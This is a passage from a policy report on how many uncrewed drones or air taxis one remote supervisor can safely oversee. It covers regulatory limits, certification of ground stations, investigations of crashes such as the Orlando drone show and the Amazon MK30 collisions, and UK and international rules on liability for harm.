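| Wing | 100 | Approved, September 2025 to September 2029 | Observers required; no paid delivery beyond the pilot's sight |
| Wing | 76 | Tested in simulation | Six supervisors |
| Wing | 50 | Approved, May to August 2025; expired | Closed areas only |
| Wing | 20 | Design figure, January 2024 | Wing must demonstrate it in flight tests |
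| Amazon | 20 | Design figure, January 2022 | For the MK27-2, which Amazon has since replaced |
| Zipline | 10 | Approved, November 2025 to July 2027 | Closed areas and observers; no paid carriage |
| Hylio | 3 | Approved, March 2024 | Crop spraying within the pilot's sight |
| Wisk | 3 | Tested in simulation, announced July 2026 | No published measurements |
| UPS Flight Forward | 1 | Starting number in its 2023 plan | Pilots in a remote operations centre |

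Wing has four different numbers, none of which shows how many drones its supervisors usually oversee during paid deliveries. The table's entries are also almost all American, because the FAA posts its waivers and exemptions online. European authorities generally do not publish the conditions of each authorisation, and the ratios reported for Europe, Australia and China mostly come from the companies. Those ratios are hard to judge without knowing whether the drones flew over a closed field or a suburb.

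Under Wing's Houston plan, the number of drones each supervisor routinely oversees would greatly affect both staffing and workload. At the plan's maximum, Wing would make 30,000 deliveries between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., or 2,000 an hour. If each flight took ten minutes, about 333 drones would be in the air on average. Wing would need 17 supervisors on duty at 20 drones each, but only four at 100 each. If a storm then left one drone in twenty needing an individual decision, each supervisor would have about one to make in the first case and four or five in the second.

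Regulators could easily publish how many drones one person routinely oversees. Companies already know which supervisor is responsible for each drone, so they could report the average and highest number per person each month.

### Whether the law should set a maximum

The Law Commission asked whether UK law should limit the number of aircraft per remote pilot. More people said yes than no, but most of those who wanted a limit did not want a fixed number. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* reports the Commission's view that a fixed limit in legislation "would risk being arbitrary" and could inhibit innovation in a young industry. The Commission therefore prefers the CAA to set a limit for each operation, and to publish guidance once it has enough experience. Each company would still have a maximum, which is close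 to what most respondents who favoured a limit wanted.

The trials and calculations support the Commission's view that one number cannot suit everyone. A legal maximum can also become a target. If Parliament allowed ten aircraft per supervisor, a company whose supervisors could safely manage only four would find it easier to argue for ten.

There is still a good case for a hard cap. Inspectors can enforce it by counting aircraft, and a supervisor can point to it when a manager asks them to take on more. It also does not depend on evidence from the company that profits from a higher number. Most importantly, a cap limits the damage from an event that nobody predicted. Trials can show how supervisors cope with ordinary faults, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare software error that disables every aircraft at once. With a cap of ten, that error would leave one supervisor with ten disabled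 aircraft instead of a hundred.

The Air Line Pilots Association made a similar argument to the FAA when it commented on Wing's design. It asked for guidelines on the maximum number of drones per pilot, special training and a second person who could intervene. The FAA replied that Wing would have to prove its design in flight at the highest ratio of drones to pilots. It added that its certification process for such drones has a limit of 20 aircraft per pilot, and that exceeding it would require extra coordination and time.

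The FAA's limit of 20 is a useful compromise because it gives companies a default but lets those with enough evidence ask for more. The CAA could publish similar defaults without waiting for legislation, with a much lower one for passenger aircraft than for small delivery drones. Air taxi companies could start with one aircraft per supervisor, then move to two and then three as they collect data from real flights. A number fixed in an Act of Parliament would be harder to correct.

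### Certifying an air taxi together with its ground station

An airliner's cockpit is part of the aircraft, so a regulator certifies them together. An uncrewed air taxi is controlled from a building that may be hundreds of miles away, using equipment that may come from a different manufacturer. Changes to the software on the supervisor's screen can affect safety as much as changes to a wing.

The FAA's criteria for Wing's Hummingbird show how to approve one person to oversee several aircraft, though they apply to a 15-pound drone. Wing must identify everything on the ground that affects the drone's airworthiness. It can name specific equipment or set minimum requirements, which must cover alerts and cyber security, among other things. It must then show by flight test that the drones are reliable at the highest ratio of drones to supervisors, and the tests may not depend on "exceptional piloting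 skill or alertness". It must also stage likely failures at that ratio, including faults in the motors, the command link, GPS and the control station.

The condition on skill and alertness is especially valuable because a company could otherwise use its best supervisors at the start of a shift, tell them what to expect, and get a result that ordinary staff could not repeat.

However, flying many aircraft at once produces evidence about the aircraft much faster than about the supervisor. Suppose one person oversees 20 drones for 150 hours without a serious failure. The drones have flown a total of 3,000 hours, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that they fail less than once in 1,000 hours. The supervisor has worked only 150 hours, which shows with the same confidence only that serious supervision errors happen less than once in 50 hours. Regulators should therefore ask for the hours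 of supervision separately.

For an air taxi, the regulator also needs to add up the delays in the aircraft, the ground station and the supervisor's work. Suppose a landing pad closes and the aircraft needs a new destination within three minutes. The warning takes five seconds to reach the screen, the supervisor takes a minute to understand it and choose a site, and the command takes another five seconds to reach the aircraft. That leaves 110 seconds for the supervisor to finish any earlier task. With the exception rates from the earlier queueing example, the wait for the supervisor would exceed 110 seconds about 4% of the time with three aircraft per supervisor and 18% with ten. The aircraft and ground station could each meet its own specification in both cases, so only an assessment of the whole chain would find the problem.

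International standards are starting to cover the equipment. Amendment 108 to Annex 8 of the Chicago Convention, which applies from 26 November 2026, contains airworthiness standards for remotely piloted aircraft systems. The Law Commission says the UK needs them because it has no certification specifications of its own for uncrewed aircraft, and its rules refer to the "applicable" parts of three existing regulations without saying which parts apply. The Commission expects the amendment to let the CAA certify ground command units separately, and to cover new designs that can fly with or without a pilot aboard under one type certificate (the approval of an aircraft's design).

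Certifying ground stations separately from aircraft would be efficient because several aircraft types could share one station. But a station that works well for supervising one aircraft may overwhelm someone supervising three, so the approval should list the permitted combinations and the number of aircraft in each.

Part IV of Annex 6, the ICAO operating standards described earlier, applies from the same date. The Law Commission's list of the topics in Part IV does not include a number of aircraft per pilot, so national regulators will probably still have to set one. The operator certificate that the Commission recommends for UK air-taxi companies would let the CAA examine the staffing and procedures that support a company's ratio of aircraft to pilots, as well as its equipment.

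Wisk has applied to the FAA to certify its Generation 6 air taxi. To carry paying passengers, Wisk or another operator would also need an air carrier certificate and permission to fly passengers without a pilot aboard. The FAA has not approved Wisk's ratio of three aircraft per supervisor, which the company has tested only in simulation.

In October 2023, China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, issued a type certificate for a pilotless passenger aircraft, EHang's two-seat EH216-S. The special conditions for the design covered the data link and the ground control station as well as the aircraft. In March 2025, the CAAC gave operator certificates to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a partner company in Hefei, initially for short sightseeing flights. The passengers have no flight controls, and staff on the ground monitor the aircraft.

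These approvals show that a regulator will accept passenger flights without a pilot aboard. They are much weaker evidence that one person can oversee several such flights, because neither EHang nor the CAAC appears to have published an approved ratio of aircraft to supervisors. Short flights on fixed routes also need fewer decisions than Wisk's planned trips of 30 to 60 miles through busy airspace.

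### A checklist for judging an application

A regulator should first consider what happens if the supervisor does nothing. A late response may cause only a delay if every aircraft can land safely by itself. But an acceptable average workload does not justify giving one person several aircraft if even one likely failure requires a person to act within seconds.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
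| What happens if the supervisor does nothing? | Tests of each likely failure with no response from the ground |
| How often does each aircraft need help? | Exception rates from real flights in similar weather and traffic |
| How long does the help take? | Times from the first alert to the aircraft's response, including the slowest cases |
| What is the worst failure that could affect every aircraft at once? | A full-ratio test that records when the last aircraft gets help |
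| Can the supervisor act on each aircraft separately? | A list of commands, and tests for orders sent to the wrong aircraft |
| Who helps when two aircraft need attention? | Staffing plans, and tests with a colleague's aircraft added |
| Did ordinary supervisors take part in the tests? | Their experience, their hours at the full ratio and how long they had been on shift |
| How many exceptions did they miss? | All misses, compared with a limit set before the tests |
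| Did the tests use the final equipment? | Software versions for both the aircraft and the ground station |
| What would make the company reduce the number? | Written limits on late responses and misses, with a duty to report them |

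## Investigating an accident for a failure of supervision

Regulators use tests to decide how many aircraft one supervisor may oversee, and an accident may reveal something the tests missed. The alert may have come too late, another aircraft may have needed help at the same moment, or the company's procedure may have been wrong. The supervisor is easy to blame for these failures because they were often the last person with the power to intervene. Investigators can tell the failures apart by working out what the supervisor could have known and done at each moment.

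### Rebuilding the timeline

An investigator needs to establish:

- when the problem began;
- when the supervisor's screen first showed it;
- when a trained person could have noticed it;
- the last moment at which an intervention could have worked;
- what else needed the supervisor's attention in the meantime.

The investigator then calculates the latest time at which the supervisor could have started dealing with the problem and still prevented the accident. This is the last moment at which the aircraft could have acted on a command in time, minus the time a command takes to reach it and the time a trained person needs to understand the problem and decide.

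| What the timeline shows | Where the failure mainly lies |
|---|---|
| The screen showed the problem too late, or not at all | Design |
| The screen showed it in time, but another urgent exception took up the whole period | Staffing, including the number of aircraft per supervisor |
| The supervisor followed the written procedure and it did not work | Procedure |
| The supervisor had time but had never practised for this event | Training |
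| The supervisor had the information, the time, the training and a working command | The supervisor |

Several rows can apply to the same accident.

### An example in seconds

Suppose one supervisor has ten delivery drones in flight. Drone 4 drifts off its route towards a radio mast just before drone 9 loses its command link.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Drone 4 starts to drift |
| 5 | A loud alert reports drone 9's lost link, and the supervisor starts dealing with it |
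| 8 | A silent yellow symbol appears beside drone 4 |
| 12 | A trained person with nothing else to do would have noticed the symbol |
| 40 | The supervisor finishes with drone 9 |
| 44 | The supervisor notices drone 4 |
| 58 | The supervisor orders drone 4 to land |
| 60 | Drone 4 hits the mast |

Drone 4 needs 15 seconds to stop and descend, and a command takes two seconds to arrive, so the supervisor had to send it by the 43-second mark. If a trained person needs 20 seconds to understand the problem and decide, the supervisor had to start by the 23-second mark.

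The full timeline shows that the supervisor was busy with drone 9 throughout the time they could have saved drone 4. They acted 14 seconds after noticing drone 4, which is faster than expected. An investigator who compared only the times of the alert and the command would find a 50-second delay and probably blame the supervisor.

The supervisor might still have been wrong to stay with drone 9. A drone without a link cannot receive commands, so drone 9's problem could probably have waited. But the display gave the less urgent problem the louder alert, which is a design failure. The supervisor's error contributed only if the company had trained them to glance at every new alert before continuing.

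The company's staffing matters too. If the software had shown the unanswered alert to a free colleague after ten seconds, the colleague would have noticed it at about 22 seconds, with one second to spare. Because that margin is so small, the company should also make the alert more prominent.

Small clock errors can change the conclusion. If the ground system's clock was 15 seconds slow, the yellow symbol actually appeared at 23 seconds. Even a supervisor with nothing else to do would have noticed it at 27 seconds, which was too late. Investigators therefore have to match the clocks of the aircraft and the ground station before they judge anyone.

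Investigators will find it hardest to establish when a trained person could have noticed the problem, because the problem looks obvious to anyone who knows how the flight ended. They can estimate that time fairly by replaying the event in a simulator for ten other supervisors, without warning them and with the same workload and time on watch. If six of them also miss the alert, retraining only the supervisor involved will not prevent the next accident.

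### The Predator B near Nogales

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, a large uncrewed aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used to patrol the Mexican border, crashed in the dark about ten nautical miles north-west of Nogales airport in Arizona. It came down within 100 yards of a house but hurt nobody. One pilot was flying one aircraft, so the accident had nothing to do with the supervision ratio, but it clearly shows how a control room can contribute to a crash.

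The pilot was at an army airfield, in a ground station with two almost identical consoles. As FlightGlobal explained, the pilot normally used one while a colleague controlled the camera from the other. Both had the full set of aircraft controls, including the one that stops the engine. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched control of the aircraft to the other console without following the checklist. This accidentally shut the fuel valve, and the engine lost all power.

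The pilot reported seeing the aircraft lose height but not knowing why. The pilot shut down the ground station's connection so that the aircraft would start its lost-link routine and climb, but it could not climb without engine power.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The pilot had 3,571 hours of flying experience, but only 27 on the Predator B. The NTSB also cited repeated console failures that nobody had fixed, poor maintenance procedures at the manufacturer and CBP's weak oversight of its programme.

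NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. Only two are for better pilot training. The others include a design that prevents accidental engine shutdowns, visual and audible alerts ranked by urgency, a readily available backup pilot, and a way to restart the engine after the link fails. The recommendations do not show what CBP changed afterwards.

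In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues used a classification method that traces an accident from a person's action back to working conditions, management and the organisation. They identified the failed displays and the failed transfer of control as the direct causes of the crash, but also found many underlying errors that the NTSB's report had not addressed.

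The pilot's mistake stopped the engine, but the ground station made that mistake easy to make and hard to diagnose, and the person who might have caught it was absent. Replacing the pilot would not have fixed either of those problems.

### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024 the company Sky Elements flew a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, with about 500 drones under one pilot. Some of the drones collided soon after take-off. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

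The mistakes came before the launch. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones were not accepting their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the show, and restarted them all. Every system then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths.

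The show was also in the wrong place. The NTSB's final report, published in September 2026 and summarised in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), found that the show's centre was about 5 metres from the intended point and its heading was about 7 degrees off. Together, these errors moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The pilot had also not updated the laptop's geofence, the virtual boundary around the show. Its buffer was 5 metres instead of the company's new standard of 1 metre, so a stray drone could travel further before crossing it.

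The first visible sign of trouble came at lift-off, when the layers of drones rose unevenly. According to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly, then came down at up to 66 mph and hit him at about 45 mph. An object dropped from 138 feet lands in about three seconds, so the pilot had almost no time to react once the drone began to fall.

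The pilot could see the drones directly and had their data on the ground station. He could pause the show, but this took several steps and might have caused more collisions. He decided it was safest to let the remaining drones finish, and they landed without further incident. FOX 35 reports that he lost control of 43 drones. The true number may be 48, because searchers recovered 43 and, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, another five probably fell into the lake.

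The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the launch site. This was an error in preparation, not in monitoring the flight, and the last good opportunity to prevent the injury was before take-off. The NTSB also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. The pilot, who had worked on about 300 shows, told investigators that another five to ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference, so time pressure probably contributed.

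The green indicators may have made matters worse. They showed that the drones were ready to fly, but a crew under pressure could easily have thought the whole show was ready.

Sky Elements says it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent checks of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. These changes address the findings well, but most still depend on people being careful. The software could also compare the show's planned position with the GPS positions of the drones on the ground, and block the launch if they do not match. This check is especially valuable with a large fleet, because one wrong entry affects every drone.

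### Two Amazon drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025 two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces the agency's files, gives most of these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scan the area from rooftop level and find no obstacles |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
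| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet from the crane |
| About 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The crane had been standing for about two hours when the first collision happened. Amazon's crews normally scanned the area once in the morning and again around midday, so an obstacle put up just after the morning scan could go unnoticed for about five hours. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* also reports that the crane went up after the scan.

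The drone's planned height was about 200 feet, and the crane's operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet. The drone hit the crane less than two minutes after leaving the delivery centre. A supervisor who did not know about the crane would have had no reason to intervene, so supervision was not the cause of the first collision. The procedure for finding new obstacles failed, and the drone's own equipment did not prevent the crash.

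Amazon had lost a drone on that side of the delivery centre before the second collision. A police sergeant said both drones were believed to be flying north-east "back to back", according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). If the second drone took the same route at the same speed, it left at about 09:56, seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. In that case, pausing take-offs during those seven minutes would have prevented the second crash.

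Whether the supervisor should have ordered a pause depends on what the screen showed. A lost-link alert alone would have been a weak reason to stop every flight, because a drone that loses its link is supposed to continue safely by itself. A sudden drop from 200 feet would have been a much stronger reason. Investigators would also need to know whether the same person was responsible for both drones and whether the company's procedure required a pause. The NTSB's narrative of the first collision mentions no supervisor, alert or command, so it does not answer these questions.

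The NTSB's files on the two collisions are factual reports, which do not give a probable cause. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the collisions and planned to resume them a day later, following an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Amazon said it had added closer visual inspections for moving obstacles such as cranes. These should find a new crane sooner, but they would not stop another drone from following one that had just crashed. Software could prevent that by automatically closing a route whenever a drone disappears on it.

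A supervisor could do even less in another MK30 crash, on 16 December 2024, when a drone lost power in flight near Pendleton, Oregon. The probable cause, as RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces it, was a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. Supervision was not the cause, and a supervisor could not have helped by commanding the drone to land once it was falling.

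### Crashes in 2026

The best documented accident of 2026 happened on 20 November in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. An Amazon MK30 drone left a package in a back garden, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away, and lost a propeller. It wobbled out of control and crashed onto a neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The crash caused minor damage and no injuries. The FAA also said in its initial report that the drone became entangled in power lines.

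The customer told a local television station that he had realised the drone was under a wire and would come up into it, so the danger was visible from the garden before the collision. The supervisor could have prevented the crash only if the screen also showed the wire and there was time to stop the climb. After the drone lost its propeller, the supervisor probably had no useful command to send.

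There is no official cause yet, and no public evidence that the supervisor made a mistake. Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that the FAA had opened an investigation. Mint reported that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that both agencies are investigating.

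A year earlier, another MK30 had caught a cable after leaving a home in Waco, Texas. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026) says that a propeller cut through the cable and the drone then landed with a motor problem. Two similar accidents suggest a weakness in how the drones detect thin cables or how Amazon chooses delivery points. Supervisors in different places are unlikely to have caused both. The NTSB chose not to investigate the Waco crash, probably because the damage was minor, so it published no findings that might have helped prevent the later accident.

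In February 2026 an MK30 also hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, causing what Amazon called minimal damage. Without a published timeline, nobody outside the company can tell whether a supervisor could have prevented the collision.

### What the cases can show

Investigators did not find in any of these accidents that a supervisor had too many independently flying aircraft to watch. This is weak evidence that current ratios are safe, because the Predator B pilot had one aircraft, the Orlando drones flew a single programmed show, and the number of drones per supervisor at Tolleson is not public. These few cases show that preparation, displays and absent colleagues can matter more than a slow reaction at the screen.

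The clearest official finding of poor monitoring concerns a small uncrewed boat. In August 2024, a motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit an uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie. The research vessel was holding its position with its cameras turned off, controlled by a pilot working from home. The NTSB concluded that nobody had monitored the vessel adequately and that it had no proper lookout, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The motorboat took about 90 seconds to cover the last half nautical mile, so a pilot with the cameras on might have had time to act. But the NTSB also found that the research vessel was hard for other boats to see and that the organisation running it had not properly assessed the risk from traffic.

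Under Part 107, a remote pilot must report an accident to the FAA if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. A supervisor who notices a failing drone and lands it safely in a field usually has nothing to report, so the public hears about some failures of supervision but almost never about the accidents that supervisors prevent.

As of early December 2026, no operator or regulator appears to publish how often supervisors intervene per flight, or how often those interventions succeed. Amazon says its drones have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and make nearly 6,000 flights a day. Assuming at least 200,000 deliveries, the Richardson and Huntington Woods crashes would amount to no more than one crash per 100,000 deliveries. The real rate could be higher, because this counts only crashes that reached the news.

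You can learn little about supervision from a crash rate, even an accurate one. Suppose one company's drones need help once in every 1,000 flights, and its supervisors fail to help in time in one of every 100 such cases. Another company's drones need help once in every 10,000 flights, but its supervisors fail in one case out of ten. If every failure leads to a crash, both companies have one crash in every 100,000 flights. The second company has better drones but much worse supervision, so it would take a bigger risk by giving each supervisor more drones.

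Regulators could tell these companies apart by requiring them to report how many exceptions needed a person and how many of those received a timely response. The reports should include a separate count of cases in which the drone landed itself without a command. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB recommended a similar system, in which operators would report every incident or malfunction affecting safety to the FAA within 30 days and the FAA would evaluate the data.

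### The records an investigator needs

A flight recorder on the aircraft can show when a problem began, but most of the timeline depends on records from the ground.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Flight data, with a copy on the ground | When the problem began and when it became too late to intervene |
| Screen contents | What the supervisor could see, including anything hidden behind another window |
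| Alerts, with their sounds and the times of any responses | When the supervisor could have noticed, and what competed for attention |
| Commands, including the selected aircraft and its reply | Whether a command was late, lost or sent to the wrong aircraft |
| Conversations and messages | Who had agreed to take over each aircraft |
| Staffing and shift times | How many aircraft each person had, how long they had been on watch and who was free to help |
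| Software versions and settings | Whether the system matched the one the company had tested |

The investigation of the Orlando accident shows why it matters to keep copies of drone data on the ground. Each drone stored its data on a memory card, and the NTSB's laboratory received cards from recovered drones. Any data on the five drones that probably fell into the lake were lost. The NTSB did not travel to the scene, and Sky Elements recovered most of the drones itself. Automatic copies that a company under investigation could not alter would make investigators less dependent on it.

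Companies should also keep the alerts from the weeks before an accident, because a slow response is easier to understand if the same alert had usually been false. They need to keep the accident records long enough for the investigation to finish, since the final report on Orlando took almost 21 months.

Without recordings of screens and conversations, a supervisor who did everything possible to prevent an accident may be unable to prove it. Supervisors may reasonably object to being recorded throughout every shift, so companies should use the recordings only for safety investigations and not to monitor how hard people are working.

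The Law Commission recommends that remotely piloted air taxis be able to detect and record information about accidents and near accidents (Recommendation 12). The UK's conditions for vertical take-off aircraft already require recorders, and the Commission wants a similar rule for remotely piloted ones. It says this would help investigators and give remote pilots the information they need for their own reports. Recommendations 26 and 27 would make flight data recorders compulsory for autonomous drones and autonomous air taxis, to help the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch prevent future accidents.

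None of the three covers a delivery drone whose supervisor can intervene. UK law treats that drone as remotely piloted, so recommendation 26 does not apply to it, and recommendation 12 covers only air taxis. The CAA could close this gap by requiring recorders when it authorises each delivery service.

The recommendations also focus on the aircraft, but a flight data recorder cannot show which alert was on the supervisor's screen or how many other drones needed help. Before the CAA lets one person oversee several aircraft, it should require companies to record the ground station as well.

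## Compensating people who are harmed

People injured by a drone crash have to claim compensation from someone with a legal duty to pay it, who is often not the person who made the mistake. For many aviation accidents, the law imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for damage whether or not anyone was at fault. That duty usually falls on the company that owns the aircraft or carries the passengers.

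In an invented example, a supervisor in England has ten delivery drones in flight. One drone's battery starts to fail, but the supervisor is dealing with another drone and misses the alert. The failing drone comes down on a pedestrian, and a court would value her injuries and lost earnings at £200,000. A delivery company owns the drones and employs the supervisor. A manufacturer supplied the drones and the software that displays the alerts.

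### Claiming from the drone's owner

Under section 76 of the *Civil Aviation Act 1982*, an aircraft's owner must pay for damage that the aircraft causes to people or property on land or water while taking off, flying or landing. The pedestrian has to prove that the drone injured her and how much she lost, but she does not have to prove negligence, so she can win without learning about the missed alert. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*, Leloudas and Bulut describe this liability as unlimited and almost without defences. The owner has to pay even if a hacker brought the drone down.

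People living near Stansted Airport relied on section 76 after a Korean Airlines jet crashed in Hatfield Forest. In the judgment, which Old Square Chambers (2020) reproduces, both sides accepted that the section creates a separate legal wrong. Leloudas and Bulut cite the case as authority that victims can recover for psychiatric injury alone. Someone who narrowly escaped a falling drone might therefore have a claim even if they were not physically injured.

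The pedestrian's own carelessness could reduce or remove her payment. Suppose she had walked under a descending drone to film it, and the court found her 20% to blame. Under the usual rule for shared fault, she would receive £160,000. But section 76 makes an exception where the victim's negligence "contributed to" the damage, and on a literal reading she would get nothing. English courts had not decided whether the literal reading is right when the Law Commission examined the question in 2024.

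The company that pays compensation is not always the one that runs the flights. If the delivery company had leased the drones for more than 14 days, and their owner employed none of the crew, the delivery company would be liable instead of the owner. On a ten-day lease, the owner would have to pay for harm caused by flights it did not control. The Law Commission proposed in 2024 that liability for uncrewed aircraft should pass to the customer only if the lease lasts more than 14 days and puts the customer in charge of operating the aircraft. Its 2026 recommendations on civil liability do not include this change.

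Section 76 also covers only people and property on the surface. If the drone had hit a helicopter in flight, its pilot, if injured, would have had to prove that someone was at fault.

### Proving that the supervisor or the company was negligent

The pedestrian could also sue for negligence. She would have to show that the supervisor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent supervisor, and so caused a foreseeable injury. Missing an alert is not automatically negligent. For example, a more urgent problem may have left the supervisor no time to act.

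If the supervisor was negligent, the employer has to compensate the pedestrian, even if it chose and trained the supervisor carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It does not normally cover independent contractors, so a company that uses self-employed supervisors might deny that it is liable, although courts look at the real working relationship as well as the contract. The pedestrian could also sue the supervisor personally, but she has little reason to, because the company has more money.

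The company may itself have been negligent by giving the supervisor too many drones. No UK statute sets a maximum, so the pedestrian would have to rely on the company's authorisation, its trials and expert witnesses to show that the number was too high. Exceeding the approved number would be strong evidence against the company. Staying within it would help the company's defence but might not be enough, particularly if its own logs showed that supervisors regularly missed alerts.

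She would also have to prove that a lower number would probably have prevented her injury. In the earlier queueing example, 6.3% of exceptions wait more than five minutes when a supervisor has ten aircraft, compared with 4.3% for eight aircraft and 2.7% for six. If a wait of that length caused her injury, a limit of eight would probably not have prevented it, because it would have eliminated only about a third of such waits. A limit of six would have eliminated 57%, just enough to show that it probably would have prevented the injury. Courts are wary of deciding such questions on statistics alone, so records of what the supervisor was doing would be better evidence.

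Someone harmed in a drone crash may be able to win a negligence claim even if nobody can explain the crash. The Law Commission cites *George v Eagle Air Services*, a 2009 case in which the Privy Council inferred negligence because a small aircraft had crashed and its operators offered no explanation. A court could draw the same inference about a drone company that kept no records from its ground station.

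### Claiming from the manufacturer

Suppose the software marked the failing battery with a silent symbol but sounded a loud alarm for a trivial problem on another drone. The manufacturer was negligent if a reasonably careful designer would have avoided this. To prove negligence, the pedestrian would need experts and access to the design records. The Law Commission expects machine learning to make such claims even harder to prove, because even an expert may be unable to tell why the software did what it did.

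The Consumer Protection Act 1987 offers her a form of strict liability against producers. She would have to prove that a product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. The Act explicitly covers aircraft, but it has several weaknesses for a claim about alert software:

- Software that the manufacturer sends over the internet may not count as a product. In a 1996 case under other legislation, the Court of Appeal treated a computer disk as goods but not the program by itself.
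- The defect must normally have existed when the producer supplied the product, which may exclude a faulty update sent a year later.
- The producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.
- The Act covers injury and damage to private property but not business property, so the delivery company cannot use it to recover the cost of the drone.

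Leloudas and Bulut argue that these gaps matter more as automation takes over from pilots, because accidents will increasingly result from defective products. They point out that 26 of the 54 drone incidents in the UK accident investigators' review for 2024 involved a component failure or a lost data link. This gives their argument some support, but a link can fail because of poor coverage or bad route planning even if the drone has no defect. Another 24 incidents were losses of control, a category that includes both technical faults and human error.

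The Law Commission concluded in 2026 that the existing strict liability rules will continue to work for uncrewed aircraft. This is convincing for the pedestrian, because section 76 applies whether or not a pilot is aboard. The Commission was less confident about product liability for AI, which it wants reviewed across all industries together. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for that review, describes the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The consultation, on the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, runs until 14 January 2027 and proposes defining "product" to include software and AI systems, even when supplied digitally.

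### How the companies divide the bill

Whether the supervisor was at fault makes little difference to the pedestrian, because the owner has to pay her in any case, but it can make a large difference to the companies.

If the owner's only liability is strict liability, section 76 entitles it to recover its whole payment from someone else who is legally liable for the same damage. If the supervisor was negligent, the delivery company is also liable as the supervisor's employer, so on a literal reading it loses this automatic right. It can still ask a court to make the manufacturer contribute, and the court will divide the cost according to each side's responsibility.

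| Cause of the injury | Who probably bears the £200,000 in the end |
|---|---|
| Defective alert display, with a supervisor who acted reasonably | Manufacturer, if it is legally liable for the defect |
| Negligent supervisor, with sound equipment | Delivery company |
| Both, with the manufacturer 60% responsible | Manufacturer £120,000, delivery company £80,000 |
| Neither, such as a bird strike | Delivery company |

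In this example, the finding that the supervisor was negligent costs the delivery company £80,000. Contracts can change the result. Leloudas and Bulut warn that manufacturers often limit their liability to commercial buyers, and they consider it unfair that the operator then pays for a defect it could neither see nor control. The problem is worse for small operators, because large ones can negotiate better terms or buy insurance.

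Other companies may share the blame, such as a drone traffic management service that sent a late warning about another aircraft. The Law Commission recommends requiring these services to be able to pay for the damage they cause. A service that relies on another provider would also need an arrangement for dividing liability with that provider.

An employer can in principle recover the compensation it has paid from the negligent employee, as the House of Lords decided in 1957 in a case about a lorry driver. British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted deliberately. Supervisors would have better protection if their employment contracts ruled out such claims.

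### If the victim is a passenger

Suppose a supervisor overseeing ten air taxis misses an alert, and one of them lands so hard that it injures a passenger. If the flight is part of an international journey, Article 17 of the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the air carrier liable for death or bodily injury from an accident on board or while passengers are getting on or off. The rule does not require a pilot. UK law applies the Convention's rules to domestic flights by licensed carriers, which is important because most air-taxi trips will be short and domestic.

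The Convention sets its limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of account based on several currencies. Those in ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) took effect on 28 December 2024:

| Loss | Limit |
|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Strict liability up to 151,880 SDR per passenger, with further liability above that |
| Delay | 6,303 SDR per passenger |
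| Baggage | 1,519 SDR per passenger |
| Cargo | 26 SDR per kilogram |

The injury figure was worth about $202,500 in October 2024, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). It is a threshold, not a cap. The airline trade association IATA (2024) states in its model ticket wording that there are no financial limits for death or bodily injury.

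Above the threshold, the supervisor's conduct affects how much the passenger can recover from the carrier. If her losses are 600,000 SDR, the carrier has to pay the first 151,880 even if nobody was at fault. It must also pay the other 448,120 unless it proves either that neither it nor its staff or agents were negligent, or that a third party was solely to blame. If the supervisor was negligent, the carrier owes the full amount. If the carrier proves that its staffing, training and supervision were all reasonable, the passenger has to pursue someone else, such as the manufacturer, for almost three-quarters of her losses.

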